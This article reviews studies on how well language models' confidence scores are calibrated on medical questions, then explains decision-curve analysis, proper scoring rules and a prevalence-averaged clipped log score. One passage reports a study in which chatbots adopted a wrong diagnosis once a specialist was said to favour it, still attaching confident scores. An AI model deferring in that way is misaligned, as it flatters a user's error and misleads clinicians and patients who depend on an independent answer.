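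Each model first answered in the role of an experienced physician and explained its choice. In a second prompt, Boie and colleagues repeated the question and the answer and asked the model to rate the answer's "uncertainty" from 0 to 100, where 100 meant "definitely certain". They read a rating of 80 as a probability of 80%, but they didn't tell the models to use the scale that way, and the prompt's wording mixed up certainty and uncertainty. They acknowledge that some of the measured error may therefore come from how each model used the scale.

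| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Accuracy doesn't explain these differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini were equally accurate, but GPT-5 Mini's ECE was 50% higher. Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but more overconfident. The order of the top two models means little, because their ECEs differ by 0.003, while the standard deviation of each model's ECE across specialties was at least 0.019.

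Each figure is the average of 20 ECEs, one per specialty, each calculated from only 100 questions. With samples this small, a perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer 90% confidence would have an average ECE of about 0.024 by chance alone, and a higher one if its scores were spread over several bins.

Average ECE across the six models ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. The researchers suggest that dermatology may be better represented in training data and that preventive medicine depends more on context. But the models were most accurate on skin diseases and least accurate on preventive medicine, so the hard-easy effect could explain the range just as well. A constant confidence of 95% would produce about the same range if accuracy were 91% on skin diseases and 81% on preventive medicine. The study didn't control for difficulty. Whatever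 the cause, high confidence scores were less reliable for preventive medicine than for skin diseases.

### Why an ECE of 0.10 doesn't mean one confident error in ten

An ECE doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low, or how high it was. Its definition therefore doesn't support Boie and colleagues' statement that an ECE of 0.10 translates into "confidently wrong" recommendations in at least one decision in ten. Four imaginary models, each of which gives the same confidence to all of its 100 answers, illustrate how loosely ECE is related to the number of confidently wrong answers.

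| Confidence in every answer | Right answers | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 90% | 80 | 0.10 | 20 |
| 80% | 80 | 0 | 20 |

The first model answers every question correctly, but its confidence scores are too low. The second gets half its answers wrong and never gives a high confidence score. The last has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero but still gives 20 confident wrong answers, because one in five answers scored at 80% is wrong even when the scores are perfectly calibrated.

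A weaker claim does hold. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its mean confidence $\bar c$ minus its accuracy $a$. Confidence can't exceed 1, so

$$\text{ECE} = \bar c - a \le 1 - a.$$

When a model is systematically overconfident, its share of wrong answers is at least as large as its expected calibration error (ECE). In preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident, the average ECE of 0.141 implies that at least 14% of their answers were wrong. The ECE doesn't measure how confident they were in those answers. To find the rate of confident errors, a tester has to choose a confidence threshold and count the wrong answers above it.

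### Specialties, question types and repeated answers

The Charité study used only stated confidence. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) compared several kinds of confidence score on 1,810 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered six common specialties, such as cardiology and paediatrics, and five that benchmarks often neglect, such as occupational therapy. A language model sorted them into six types, including diagnosis, treatment and definition. The main tests used ten open models: six general ones, two trained for reasoning and two trained on medical text.

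The best method overall was semantic entropy, a form of consistency-based confidence. The model answers ten times with the options in a different order each time. If a share $f_k$ of the answers chooses option $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k f_k \log f_k.$$

It is zero when all ten answers agree. This method did well on calibration and discrimination, while most methods that need only one answer did badly on both. Stated confidence was more reliable in larger models.

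So one method came out ahead, but no model did. The table gives semantic-entropy results for five of the ten models.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.2% | 0.868 | 0.101 | 0.153 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 0.781 | 0.030 | 0.169 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.4% | 0.873 | 0.040 | 0.104 |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 83.7% | 0.852 | 0.081 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (reasoning) | 76.7% | 0.898 | 0.119 | 0.113 |

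In a second run with more randomness in the sampling, the best AUROC, ECE and Brier score among the ten models each came from a different model. Llama 3.1 70B was best on none of these measures but close on all three. The added randomness made DeepSeek-R1 less accurate and worse calibrated than in the main run, where it was the best-calibrated model in about half the specialties. The highest AUROC in the main run came from the tiny Llama 3.2 3B. A weak model can rank its answers well because many of its mistakes are on questions where its answers vary between samples, while a strong model's few remaining mistakes are more likely to be ones it repeats every time.

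Results also varied by specialty and question type. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1 answered about 89% of questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B about 85%, but Llama was better calibrated. OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model, was the most accurate on questions about procedures but had the worst calibration and discrimination on them.

The test appears to be faulty in one specialty, speech-language pathology. Every model scored between 27% and 35% there, barely above guessing, including GPT-4.1, which scored at least 87% in the other ten specialties. GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones, yet Testoni and Calixto report an average of 0.016 for its ECE and Brier score. With that AUROC and an accuracy of 31%, the Brier score alone should be about 0.21 or higher, so these figures can't all be correct.

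Testoni and Calixto also used conformal calibration to produce sets of options that should contain the correct answer 90% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's sets contained it 93.8% of the time and averaged 1.18 options. Llama 3.1 70B's sets contained it 85.5% of the time, and the rate was below 90% in every specialty tested. With 870 test questions, a shortfall this large is unlikely to be chance, so the questions used to set the cut-off probably differed in kind from the test questions.

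Sampling ten answers is slow, so the researchers tried a faster score for the two reasoning models. It uses the length of the written reasoning, the number of questions in it and the number of times "Wait" appears. This score performed nearly as well as semantic entropy on common specialties but, unlike semantic entropy, needed 40% of the questions, with their answers, for training. The signals also differ between models. More uses of "Wait" were associated with wrong answers in DeepSeek-R1 and with right ones in s1.1.

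### Estimating the confidence of reasoning models

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger benchmark, presented at the EACL language-processing conference in March 2026. It contains 347,496 answers, with their reasoning, from six open models of 4 to 33 billion parameters, including Qwen3 14B and QwQ 32B. The questions cover medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. The benchmark leaves out repeated sampling because generating long reasoning many times takes too much computation.

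Most of the methods are small networks that learn to predict whether an answer is right. These networks trained on 10,000 questions from ten datasets, and the test used about 52,000 questions from six others. The medical training questions came from MedQA and the medical test questions from MedMCQA, so the benchmark includes some distribution shift. The table gives averages over the six models and six test sets.

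| What the method uses | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.279 | 0.307 | 0.603 |
| Internal state at one step of the reasoning | 0.197 | 0.251 | 0.598 |
| Statistics of token probabilities | 0.178 | 0.222 | 0.639 |
| Internal states as a sequence | 0.165 | 0.222 | 0.653 |
| Internal states as a simple graph | 0.150 | 0.216 | 0.653 |
| Internal states as a densely linked graph | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.656 |
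| Full text of the reasoning | 0.160 | 0.217 | 0.672 |
| Full text plus its division into steps | 0.148 | 0.211 | 0.670 |

In the table reported by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, methods with a low ECE tend to have a high AUROC too. The last method has the best ECE, and its AUROC is only 0.002 below the best, a gap far smaller than the variation between models. These results hardly support the paper's conclusion that calibration and discrimination have a persistent trade-off, which it draws because no method has the best score on both.

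More seriously, all the methods separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.672 at best. MedMCQA was the hardest test set for calibration, and accuracy there barely rose with confidence for nearly every method. Stated confidence was at a disadvantage on ECE because it had no training on labelled answers, but simple recalibration wouldn't have improved its AUROC.

The two benchmarks thus disagree less than they seem to. Only semantic entropy did well on both measures in Testoni and Calixto's benchmark, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues didn't test anything like it.

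### When no listed answer is right

An exam question always has a right option, but a doctor may be considering only wrong diagnoses. In *When Confidence Fails* (August 2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues tested five models on 500 MedMCQA questions and then changed the questions in two ways.

The first change added a warning, for example that some clinical details might be incomplete, but left the details unchanged. Under the strongest warning, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 82.8% to 83.6%, while its mean confidence fell from 80.9% to 79.8%. No details were missing and the models were right about as often as before, so a well-calibrated model had no reason to lower its confidence. But the researchers interpret the small drop as a failure to respond to uncertainty. The warnings had some effect on GPT-4o, whose rate of wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence fell from 18.0%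 to 13.0%.

In the second and more revealing change, the researchers replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which then counted as correct.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, right option removed | Confidence, original | Confidence, right option removed | Confident errors, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 80.9% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
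| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 38.2% | 90.9% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 70.6% | 36.8% | 90.1% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 15.6% | 90.8% | 97.0% | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 23.8% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 abstained only half as often as GPT-4o, but it made the fewest confident errors and its confidence fell the most. Which of the two is safer depends on whether the user sees the confidence score. Even GPT-5's confidence fell by only 12 points, however, while accuracy fell by 64, and Llama's confidence rose.

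The replacement option, that the facts were insufficient, isn't quite the right answer to these questions. The clinical information was still complete, and only the true diagnosis was missing from the list. "None of the above" would have been a fairer test, and some models might have chosen it more often. Several of the paper's ECE values are also lower than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which is mathematically impossible, so the mean confidence is a safer guide to calibration.

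GPT-4o's confidence was about 12 points too high on the original questions but about 11 points too low in the study by Omar and colleagues, although its accuracy was similar. Their prompt made each model divide 100% among the four options, which may lead it to assign some of that total to answers it would otherwise rule out.

### Chatbots that look at medical images

Which of two models has the better confidence scores can also depend on the metric. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on 200 patients with blistering diseases of the mouth, 50 for each of four diseases. The models received a photograph and clinical details for each patient, assigned a probability to each disease, and rated their confidence as low (below 50%), moderate (50–79%) or high (80% or more). Specialists had confirmed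 every diagnosis by biopsy, but the models didn't see those results.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini Pro 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses | 184 of 200 | 172 of 200 |
| Brier score of the chosen diagnosis | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| ECE | 0.251 | 0.083 |
| Right at low confidence | 4 of 18 | no cases |
| Right at moderate confidence | 92 of 94 | 52 of 72 |
| Right at high confidence | 88 of 88 | 120 of 128 |

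Claude had a slightly lower Brier score than Gemini, though the difference could be due to chance, while Gemini had a much lower ECE. As the lower rows show, Claude was right 92% of the time, but its confidence averaged only around 70%. ECE penalises that underconfidence in full, whereas in the Brier score Claude's higher accuracy and better discrimination offset it. Fourteen of Claude's 16 mistakes were among its 18 low-confidence answers.

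Recalibration would therefore help Claude far more than Gemini. If the observed accuracy at each level replaced the stated confidence, Claude's Brier score would fall to about 0.025, while Gemini's would stay near 0.11. This overstates the improvement because the correction is fitted and tested on the same 200 cases, but the difference is large. Claude's uncorrected Brier score was worse than the 0.074 that a constant confidence of 92% would have given. Claude's results are also a real example of a high ECE without confident errors, since all 88 of its high-confidence diagnoses were right.

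The task was easier than diagnosis in a clinic, because the models had only four diseases to choose from. For 12 patients, both models mistook linear IgA disease for mucous membrane pemphigoid. The two diseases can look alike in the mouth, and telling them apart may require a biopsy.

In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of confidence on 94 quiz cases with five options each. Every model answered each case 20 times. The researchers' own score multiplies the share of runs that chose an answer by the mean confidence stated in those runs. If 12 of 20 runs choose an answer with a mean confidence of 80%, the answer's score is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

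| Model | Accuracy, first answer | ECE, first stated confidence | ECE, share of runs | ECE, combined score | AUROC, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.208 | 0.168 | 0.122 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.098 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 0.340 | 0.304 | 0.192 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.468 | 0.413 | 0.356 | 0.629 |

For all four models, stated confidence had a worse Brier score than a constant equal to the model's accuracy. The combined score did better, but part of its advantage in calibration comes from multiplying two numbers below 1, which always gives a smaller number. That helps when a model is overconfident but would make calibration worse otherwise. Han and colleagues also devised the score after seeing the data, and with 94 cases the confidence intervals overlap widely. For GPT-5, 20 runs took an average of 29 minutes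 per case.

Chatbots can be almost as sure of a wrong reading as of a right one. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, a study of heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, reports that Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when it read the heart tracing correctly and 92.7% when it didn't. Gemini's Brier score was 0.400, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always stating 50% confidence. ChatGPT scored 0.230, although its confidence also differed by only 2.4 points between right and wrong readings.

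### What exam questions leave out

Newer models have replaced all six from the Charité study, and some later tests go beyond exam questions. Multiple-choice questions give a model a hint, since one of the options has to be right. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) instead asked five chatbots to name the most likely diagnosis in their own words. In March 2026, they tested ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 dental cases in Turkish, half with an image. They left the chatbots' extended reasoning modes off. Accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 65.0%.

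The researchers then added a sentence saying that a specialist had found the case consistent with a particular wrong diagnosis. Accuracy fell to between 28.5% and 44.0%, and confidence no longer differed significantly between right and wrong answers. If a doctor mentions a mistaken first impression, a model can therefore repeat it and attach a confidence score. Exam questions can't reveal this problem because they don't include anyone's opinion.

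Exam questions supply every relevant fact at once, whereas a doctor who is unsure can ask the patient more questions or order a test. The review *Large language models in healthcare* notes that exam scores are weak evidence of how well models handle incomplete or contradictory data, and that only a minority of studies report calibration.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) tests AI systems, some of them running Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, that search real patient records to settle questions such as whether a hospital followed a treatment protocol. A system can answer yes or no, or say that data are missing or that the case remains medically ambiguous. On 750 cases, the best of the 16 systems matched the reference verdict 76.1% of the time. All 16 gave a definite verdict on undecidable cases more often than they withheld one on decidable cases. Several AI models set the reference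 verdicts using clinicians' rules, and clinicians checked only a sample. The tested systems give no probabilities with their verdicts, so the results are evidence of too little caution but do not measure calibration.

Exams count all wrong answers equally, but some errors do more harm than others. After a brain aneurysm bursts, some patients lose blood supply to part of the brain, and calling such a patient low-risk can delay treatment. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* reports that a language model made this mistake for 11.7% of the affected patients in the first phase of care and 3.3% in the last. Two intensive-care specialists made it for 11.7–15.0% in the first phase and 16.7–23.3% in the last.

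The model achieved this by being more cautious, not by telling patients apart better. It rated only 30.5% of the patients who stayed well as low-risk, compared with about 53% for the specialists. Its stated confidence did not help identify the dangerous errors, since it averaged about 74% for right predictions and 73% for wrong ones. About a quarter of its predictions with a confidence of 75 or more were wrong, which is roughly the error rate such a score implies. But a 25% risk of error matters more when the error is a missed loss of blood supply to the brain than when it is an unnecessary scan.

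## Weighting a hospital risk score by error costs and disease frequency

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC don't reflect how harmful each kind of error is in a particular hospital. Suppose a hospital decides whom to treat using a risk score, a model's estimate of the probability that a patient has a disease. If failing to treat a sick patient is nine times as bad as treating a healthy one, the threshold for treatment is 10%, and miscalibration does harm only when it puts a patient's score on the wrong side of that threshold.

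Take 1,000 patients in two groups of 500, and two models that each give everyone in a group the same score.

| | Low-risk group | High-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have the disease | 14% | 50% |
| Score from model A | 6% | 50% |
| Score from model B | 14% | 58% |

The models have the same ECE (0.04), Brier score (0.188) and AUROC (0.71). But with a threshold of 10%, using model A leaves the low-risk group untreated and misses 70 cases, which is as bad as 630 false alarms. Using model B means treating that group, which causes 430 false alarms. Model A therefore does more harm, equivalent to 200 extra false alarms. Model B's scores for the high-risk group are as far off as model A's are for the low-risk group, but the error doesn't change who gets treated, because 50% and 58% are both above the threshold.

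*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that counts miscalibration only where it could change a decision. It builds on net benefit, a measure of clinical usefulness, and accounts for differences in disease frequency between hospitals.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For a threshold $t$ and $n$ patients, the net benefit of a model is

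$$\text{NB}(t) = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The last factor is the exchange rate between the two errors. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one detected case. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains that a net benefit of 0.07 is worth as much as finding seven cases per 100 patients without any false alarms. A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against the threshold, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. These are four points on the curves for the two example models.

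| Threshold | False alarms as bad as one miss | Model A | Model B | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.284 | 0.284 | 0.284 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.222 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.150 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.8 | 0 | −0.056 | −0.511 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10%, model B is the better model but no better than treating everyone, so a hospital doesn't need either model. At 20%, both models are useful and equally good. At 55%, model B does harm because it recommends treatment for patients whose true risk is only 50%. Vickers and colleagues recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit across all the thresholds that reasonable doctors and patients might hold.

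Flores and colleagues use a different version of net benefit. It gives credit for true negatives instead of subtracting false positives:

$$\text{NB}'(t) = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} + \frac{\text{true negatives}}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

At a 10% threshold, model A now gets 0.298 and model B gets 0.320. The difference is still 0.022, because the two versions differ by a constant within any one group of patients. But the values themselves are not comparable between papers. If 10% of patients have the disease, a perfect model gets 0.10 at this threshold in the original version and 0.20 in the new one.

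### When the disease is rarer than in the training data

Developers often train medical models on data in which half the patients are sick, because a model learns little from data with hardly any cases. The scores are then too high for a hospital where the disease is less common. If prevalence was $\pi_0$ in the development data and is $\pi$ in the hospital, Bayes' rule turns the old score $s$ into a new score $s'$:

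$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

A score of 0.3 means odds of 3:7. When prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, the overall odds of disease fall from 1:1 to 1:9, so the patient's odds also fall by a factor of nine, to 1:21, or a probability of about 0.045. A doctor would treat this patient based on the original score but not the adjusted one. In this hospital, only patients with an original score of at least 0.5 reach the 10% treatment threshold.

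The adjustment assumes that sick patients look the same in both places, that healthy patients do too, and that only the proportions differ. Statisticians call this label shift. The assumption is plausible when the disease causes the signs the model uses, but it fails if, for example, one hospital sees mostly early cases and the other mostly advanced ones. The original scores must also be calibrated for the development data, since the formula carries any error in the odds over to the new hospital.

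### From one threshold to all of them

Net benefit evaluates a risk score at one threshold at a time. In 1989 Mark Schervish showed that every proper scoring rule adds up the costs of decisions at many thresholds, and that the rules differ only in how much weight they give each threshold. The Brier score is the simplest case because it weights all thresholds equally.

The first step is to scale the two costs so that they sum to 1. A false alarm then costs $c$ and a miss costs $1-c$, so $c$ is also the cost threshold.

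Next, take a sick patient with a score of 0.3. Every doctor whose threshold is above 0.3 leaves this patient untreated, at a cost of $1-c$. Adding up these costs over all thresholds, with equal weight, gives

$$\int_{0.3}^{1}(1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-0.3)^2}{2} = 0.245.$$

For a healthy patient with the same score, every doctor whose threshold is below 0.3 raises a false alarm, at a cost of $c$:

$$\int_{0}^{0.3}c\,dc = \frac{0.3^2}{2} = 0.045.$$

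Each result is half the squared difference between the score and the outcome. The average over all patients is therefore half the Brier score.

Finally, change the weights. If each threshold has weight $1/(c(1-c))$, the total for a sick patient with score $s$ is

$$\int_s^1 \frac{1-c}{c(1-c)}\,dc = \int_s^1\frac{dc}{c} = -\ln s,$$

and for a healthy one it is $-\ln(1-s)$. That is log loss. Other weights give other proper scoring rules. All of them reward honesty for the same reason, which is that the true probability leads to the best decision at every threshold, so no other report can lower the expected total.

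Model A causes wrong decisions at thresholds between 6% and 14%, and model B at thresholds between 50% and 58%. The two models have the same Brier score because both ranges are eight points wide and the Brier score weights them equally. Log loss gives a threshold of 10% nearly three times the weight of one at 54%, so model B scores better on it.

Half of the Brier score's weight falls on thresholds above 50%, which make sense only if a false alarm is worse than a miss. Thresholds between 5% and 20% get just 15% of the weight. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers objected in 2017 that an average over thresholds no clinician would use is of little help in judging clinical value. The same objection applies to log loss, which also covers the whole range.

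### One cost ratio and a range of prevalences

In response, Flores and colleagues fix the cost ratio and let prevalence vary only between a lower bound $a$ and an upper bound $b$, which can come from experts, surveys or earlier estimates. Schervish's result is still useful here, because halving the odds of disease affects a decision exactly as doubling the odds at the threshold does.

Each patient then has a break-even prevalence $r$, at which the adjusted score equals the threshold. The doctor treats the patient if prevalence is above $r$ and doesn't if it is below. With a threshold of 10%, a patient who scores 0.3 on balanced data has a break-even prevalence of 20.6%. The decision is therefore right at every prevalence above 20.6% if the patient is sick, and at every prevalence below it if the patient is healthy.

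The proposed measure averages net benefit over the range. It spreads the weight evenly over the log odds of prevalence because disease rates can differ tenfold or more between populations. Between one in 10,000 and one in 100, this puts about half the weight below one in 1,000. An even average over prevalence itself would put only 9% there. In terms of break-even prevalences, the result is

$$\frac{1}{L}\left[\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{sick}}\,\ln\frac{1-r}{1-b} \;+\; \frac{c}{1-c}\,\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{healthy}}\,\ln\frac{r}{a}\right], \qquad L = \ln\frac{b}{1-b}-\ln\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

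Any $r$ below $a$ counts as $a$, and any $r$ above $b$ counts as $b$. This step is the clipping that gives the clipped log score its name. Higher is better, unlike with ordinary log loss. (The preprint has an extra factor of 2 in this formula, which would give a perfect model an accuracy of 200% when both errors cost the same. It doesn't affect which model wins.)

Suppose prevalence is between 5% and 30%. A sick patient who scores 0.3 earns $\ln(0.794/0.7) = 0.126$, out of a possible 0.305, because doctors would treat this patient only in hospitals where prevalence is near the top of the range. A sick patient who scores 0.02 or 0.1 earns nothing, because no hospital in the range would treat them. Only scores between about 0.21 and 0.68 can lead to different decisions in different hospitals, so the model needs good calibration only there.

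Fixing the cost ratio limits the measure. Flores and colleagues can extend it to uncertain costs, but the formulas then contain dilogarithms, which few practitioners know, and they leave a simpler version to future work. They also note that unequal costs can be expressed in several ways, which agree at any single cost ratio but can give different results when averaged over a range. The bounds on prevalence can also become outdated as patients or screening policies change.

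### What accuracy and AUROC leave out

Accuracy weights false positives and false negatives equally and is measured at a single disease prevalence. A model that classifies every patient as healthy is 90% accurate where 10% of patients are sick and 95% accurate where 5% are, although it doesn't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones in either setting.

AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, but it doesn't measure calibration. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every score from a prostate cancer model by ten. AUROC stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it is 4% and decide against a biopsy. In a real comparison, reported in *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*, a model called Sunnybrook ranked men by their risk of prostate cancer better than its rival, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated.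 A urologist couldn't choose between the models from those two facts alone.

Flores and colleagues add a less familiar criticism of AUROC. They show that, for a calibrated model, AUROC is a kind of average accuracy over many prevalences, weighted according to the model's own scores. It can therefore weight prevalences differently for two models trained on the same patients. With the clipped log score, the evaluator chooses the range of prevalences and uses it for every model.

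| Measure | Unequal costs | Changing prevalence | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No | No | Only at a score of 50% |
| AUROC | No | Yes, but the model's scores set the mix | No |
| Net benefit | Yes, at one threshold | No | Only at the threshold |
| Clipped log score | Yes, at one cost ratio | Yes, within chosen bounds | Only where decisions could change |

Other specialists still want AUROC in every report. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the scores of patients with and without the condition. Flores and colleagues object to such combinations because AUROC and calibration error have different units, so nobody can say how much of one makes up for a given amount of the other. This is a problem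 for a hospital choosing between two models, but separate measures are more useful to a developer who wants to know what is wrong with a model.

Researchers rarely follow either recommendation. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, used the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to identify the measures used in 2,610 papers from three AI conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy. At the third, which specialises in health, AUROC was the most common measure. Fewer than 15% used a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

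### Deaths in intensive care

Flores and colleagues demonstrated the method on APACHE IV, a standard score that estimates an intensive-care patient's risk of dying in hospital. They used the freely available part of eICU, a collection of American intensive-care records. Accuracy and AUROC were both higher for Black patients than for white patients, which suggests that the score worked better for Black patients.

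Flores and colleagues averaged accuracy over prevalences between the two groups' death rates, so that both groups faced the same conditions. On this new measure, APACHE IV performed worse for Black patients throughout the range, even though its ordinary accuracy was higher for them. That advantage came entirely from the difference in death rates. They also compared the original scores with perfectly recalibrated ones. APACHE IV was better at separating patients who died from survivors among Black patients than among white patients, but it was badly miscalibrated for Black patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white ones. Both effects are in the same units, so they can be compared directly, and the miscalibration outweighed the better separation.

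But the evidence for a real difference is very weak. About 10% of the patients died and about 10% were Black, so only about 1% were Black patients who died. The gap was well within the 95% confidence interval, and Flores and colleagues write that nothing can really be concluded from the public data. In the full eICU collection, they found the same pattern, but the gap was much smaller. The score worked about equally well for both groups there, and most of the remaining difference in usefulness came from prevalence.

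The example also uses accuracy, which counts both errors equally, so it doesn't test the method with unequal costs. Unequal costs would make the results less certain, since a few patients with large weights can dominate the total. The authors call this an unsolved problem.

The second weakness is the assumption of label shift. Flores and colleagues say this assumption suits diagnosis, where a disease already exists and causes its signs, but not forecasts of future events. Predicting death in hospital seems to be a forecast. If one group has a lower death rate because its patients arrive less ill, its survivors will also have lower scores than the other group's survivors, and the adjustment for prevalence will be wrong. A test that detects an existing infection would have been a better example.

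### Who sets the costs

The clipped log score, like any other method of this kind, needs a cost ratio supplied from outside. One way to get it is to ask doctors about thresholds instead of costs. Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who would never do a biopsy at a risk of 1% and would always do one at 99%. The doctor then considers 2% and 98%, and so on, until the answer is no longer clear. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

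Patients differ in how they weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy. A man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, according to *Extensions to decision curve analysis*. A father of young children may want a biopsy at a much lower risk than an older man who dislikes invasive procedures. Surgery for prostate cancer can involve a choice between two lasting harms. Removing the seminal vesicles, two glands next to the prostate, can cause incontinence, while leaving them in place risks a return of the cancer if it has spread there, as *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* explains.

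A threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Suppose a drug prevents one heart attack in ten and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. At a 10% risk of heart attack, it prevents one attack per 100 patients and causes one side effect, so the threshold is 10%. If a better drug prevents one in five with the same rate of side effects, the threshold falls to 5%. Hospitals therefore need to review their thresholds when treatments improve, even if nobody has changed how they weigh a heart attack against a side effect.

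Another approach derives the ratio from monetary costs. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) does this for the detection of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. A false alarm means paying for a confirmatory test and a doctor's time. The paper assumes that a miss has a 2.5% chance of leading to a stroke, which costs $44,929 to treat, so a miss costs about $1,120 on average. If the test and the doctor's time together cost $125, a miss is nine times as expensive as a false alarm and the threshold is again 10%. The paper also considers a 3.7% chance of a stroke, which would lower the threshold to 7%. The calculation is easy to check and update, but it leaves out the harm a stroke does to the patient, so it probably sets the threshold too high.

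### When people disagree about the costs

In their appendix, Flores and colleagues use the example of syphilis, describing a missed case as 10 to 100 times as costly as unnecessary treatment. That puts the threshold between 1% and 9%. They choose a ratio of 30 for illustration, but a hospital would have to defend the ratio it chose.

The companion paper handles this case by fixing prevalence and averaging over a range of thresholds. The arithmetic is similar. The method clips the scores to that range, computes a Brier score or log loss, and subtracts the part that even a perfect model would incur. Flores, Schiff and colleagues tried it on tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer. Experts have recommended treatment from a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, which means they regard a missed case as 32 to 59 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The table compares four models, two of them built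 with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

| Model | AUROC | Brier score, all thresholds | Brier score, thresholds of 1.66–3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without breast density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| Logistic regression with breast density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost, tuned to a threshold of 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.000545 |

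The tuned model has by far the worst ordinary Brier score but the best one in the range where the experts disagree. A hospital could choose it without deciding which expert is right. Moderate changes to the bounds did not change the ranking.

Still, someone has to choose the bounds, and published ranges vary. Vickers and colleagues stop at 20% for a prostate biopsy because they consider it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before agreeing to one. *A panel of kallikrein markers can reduce unnecessary biopsy for prostate cancer*, a Swedish study from 2008, used 10% to 40%. The ranges differ partly because the Swedish one refers to any prostate cancer and the 20% limit to the dangerous kind. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026), on screening for opioid misuse, averages net benefit from 5% to 50%. A missed case is treated as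 19 times as bad as a false alarm at 5% and as equally bad at 50%, so the average may not represent anyone's view of how the two errors compare.

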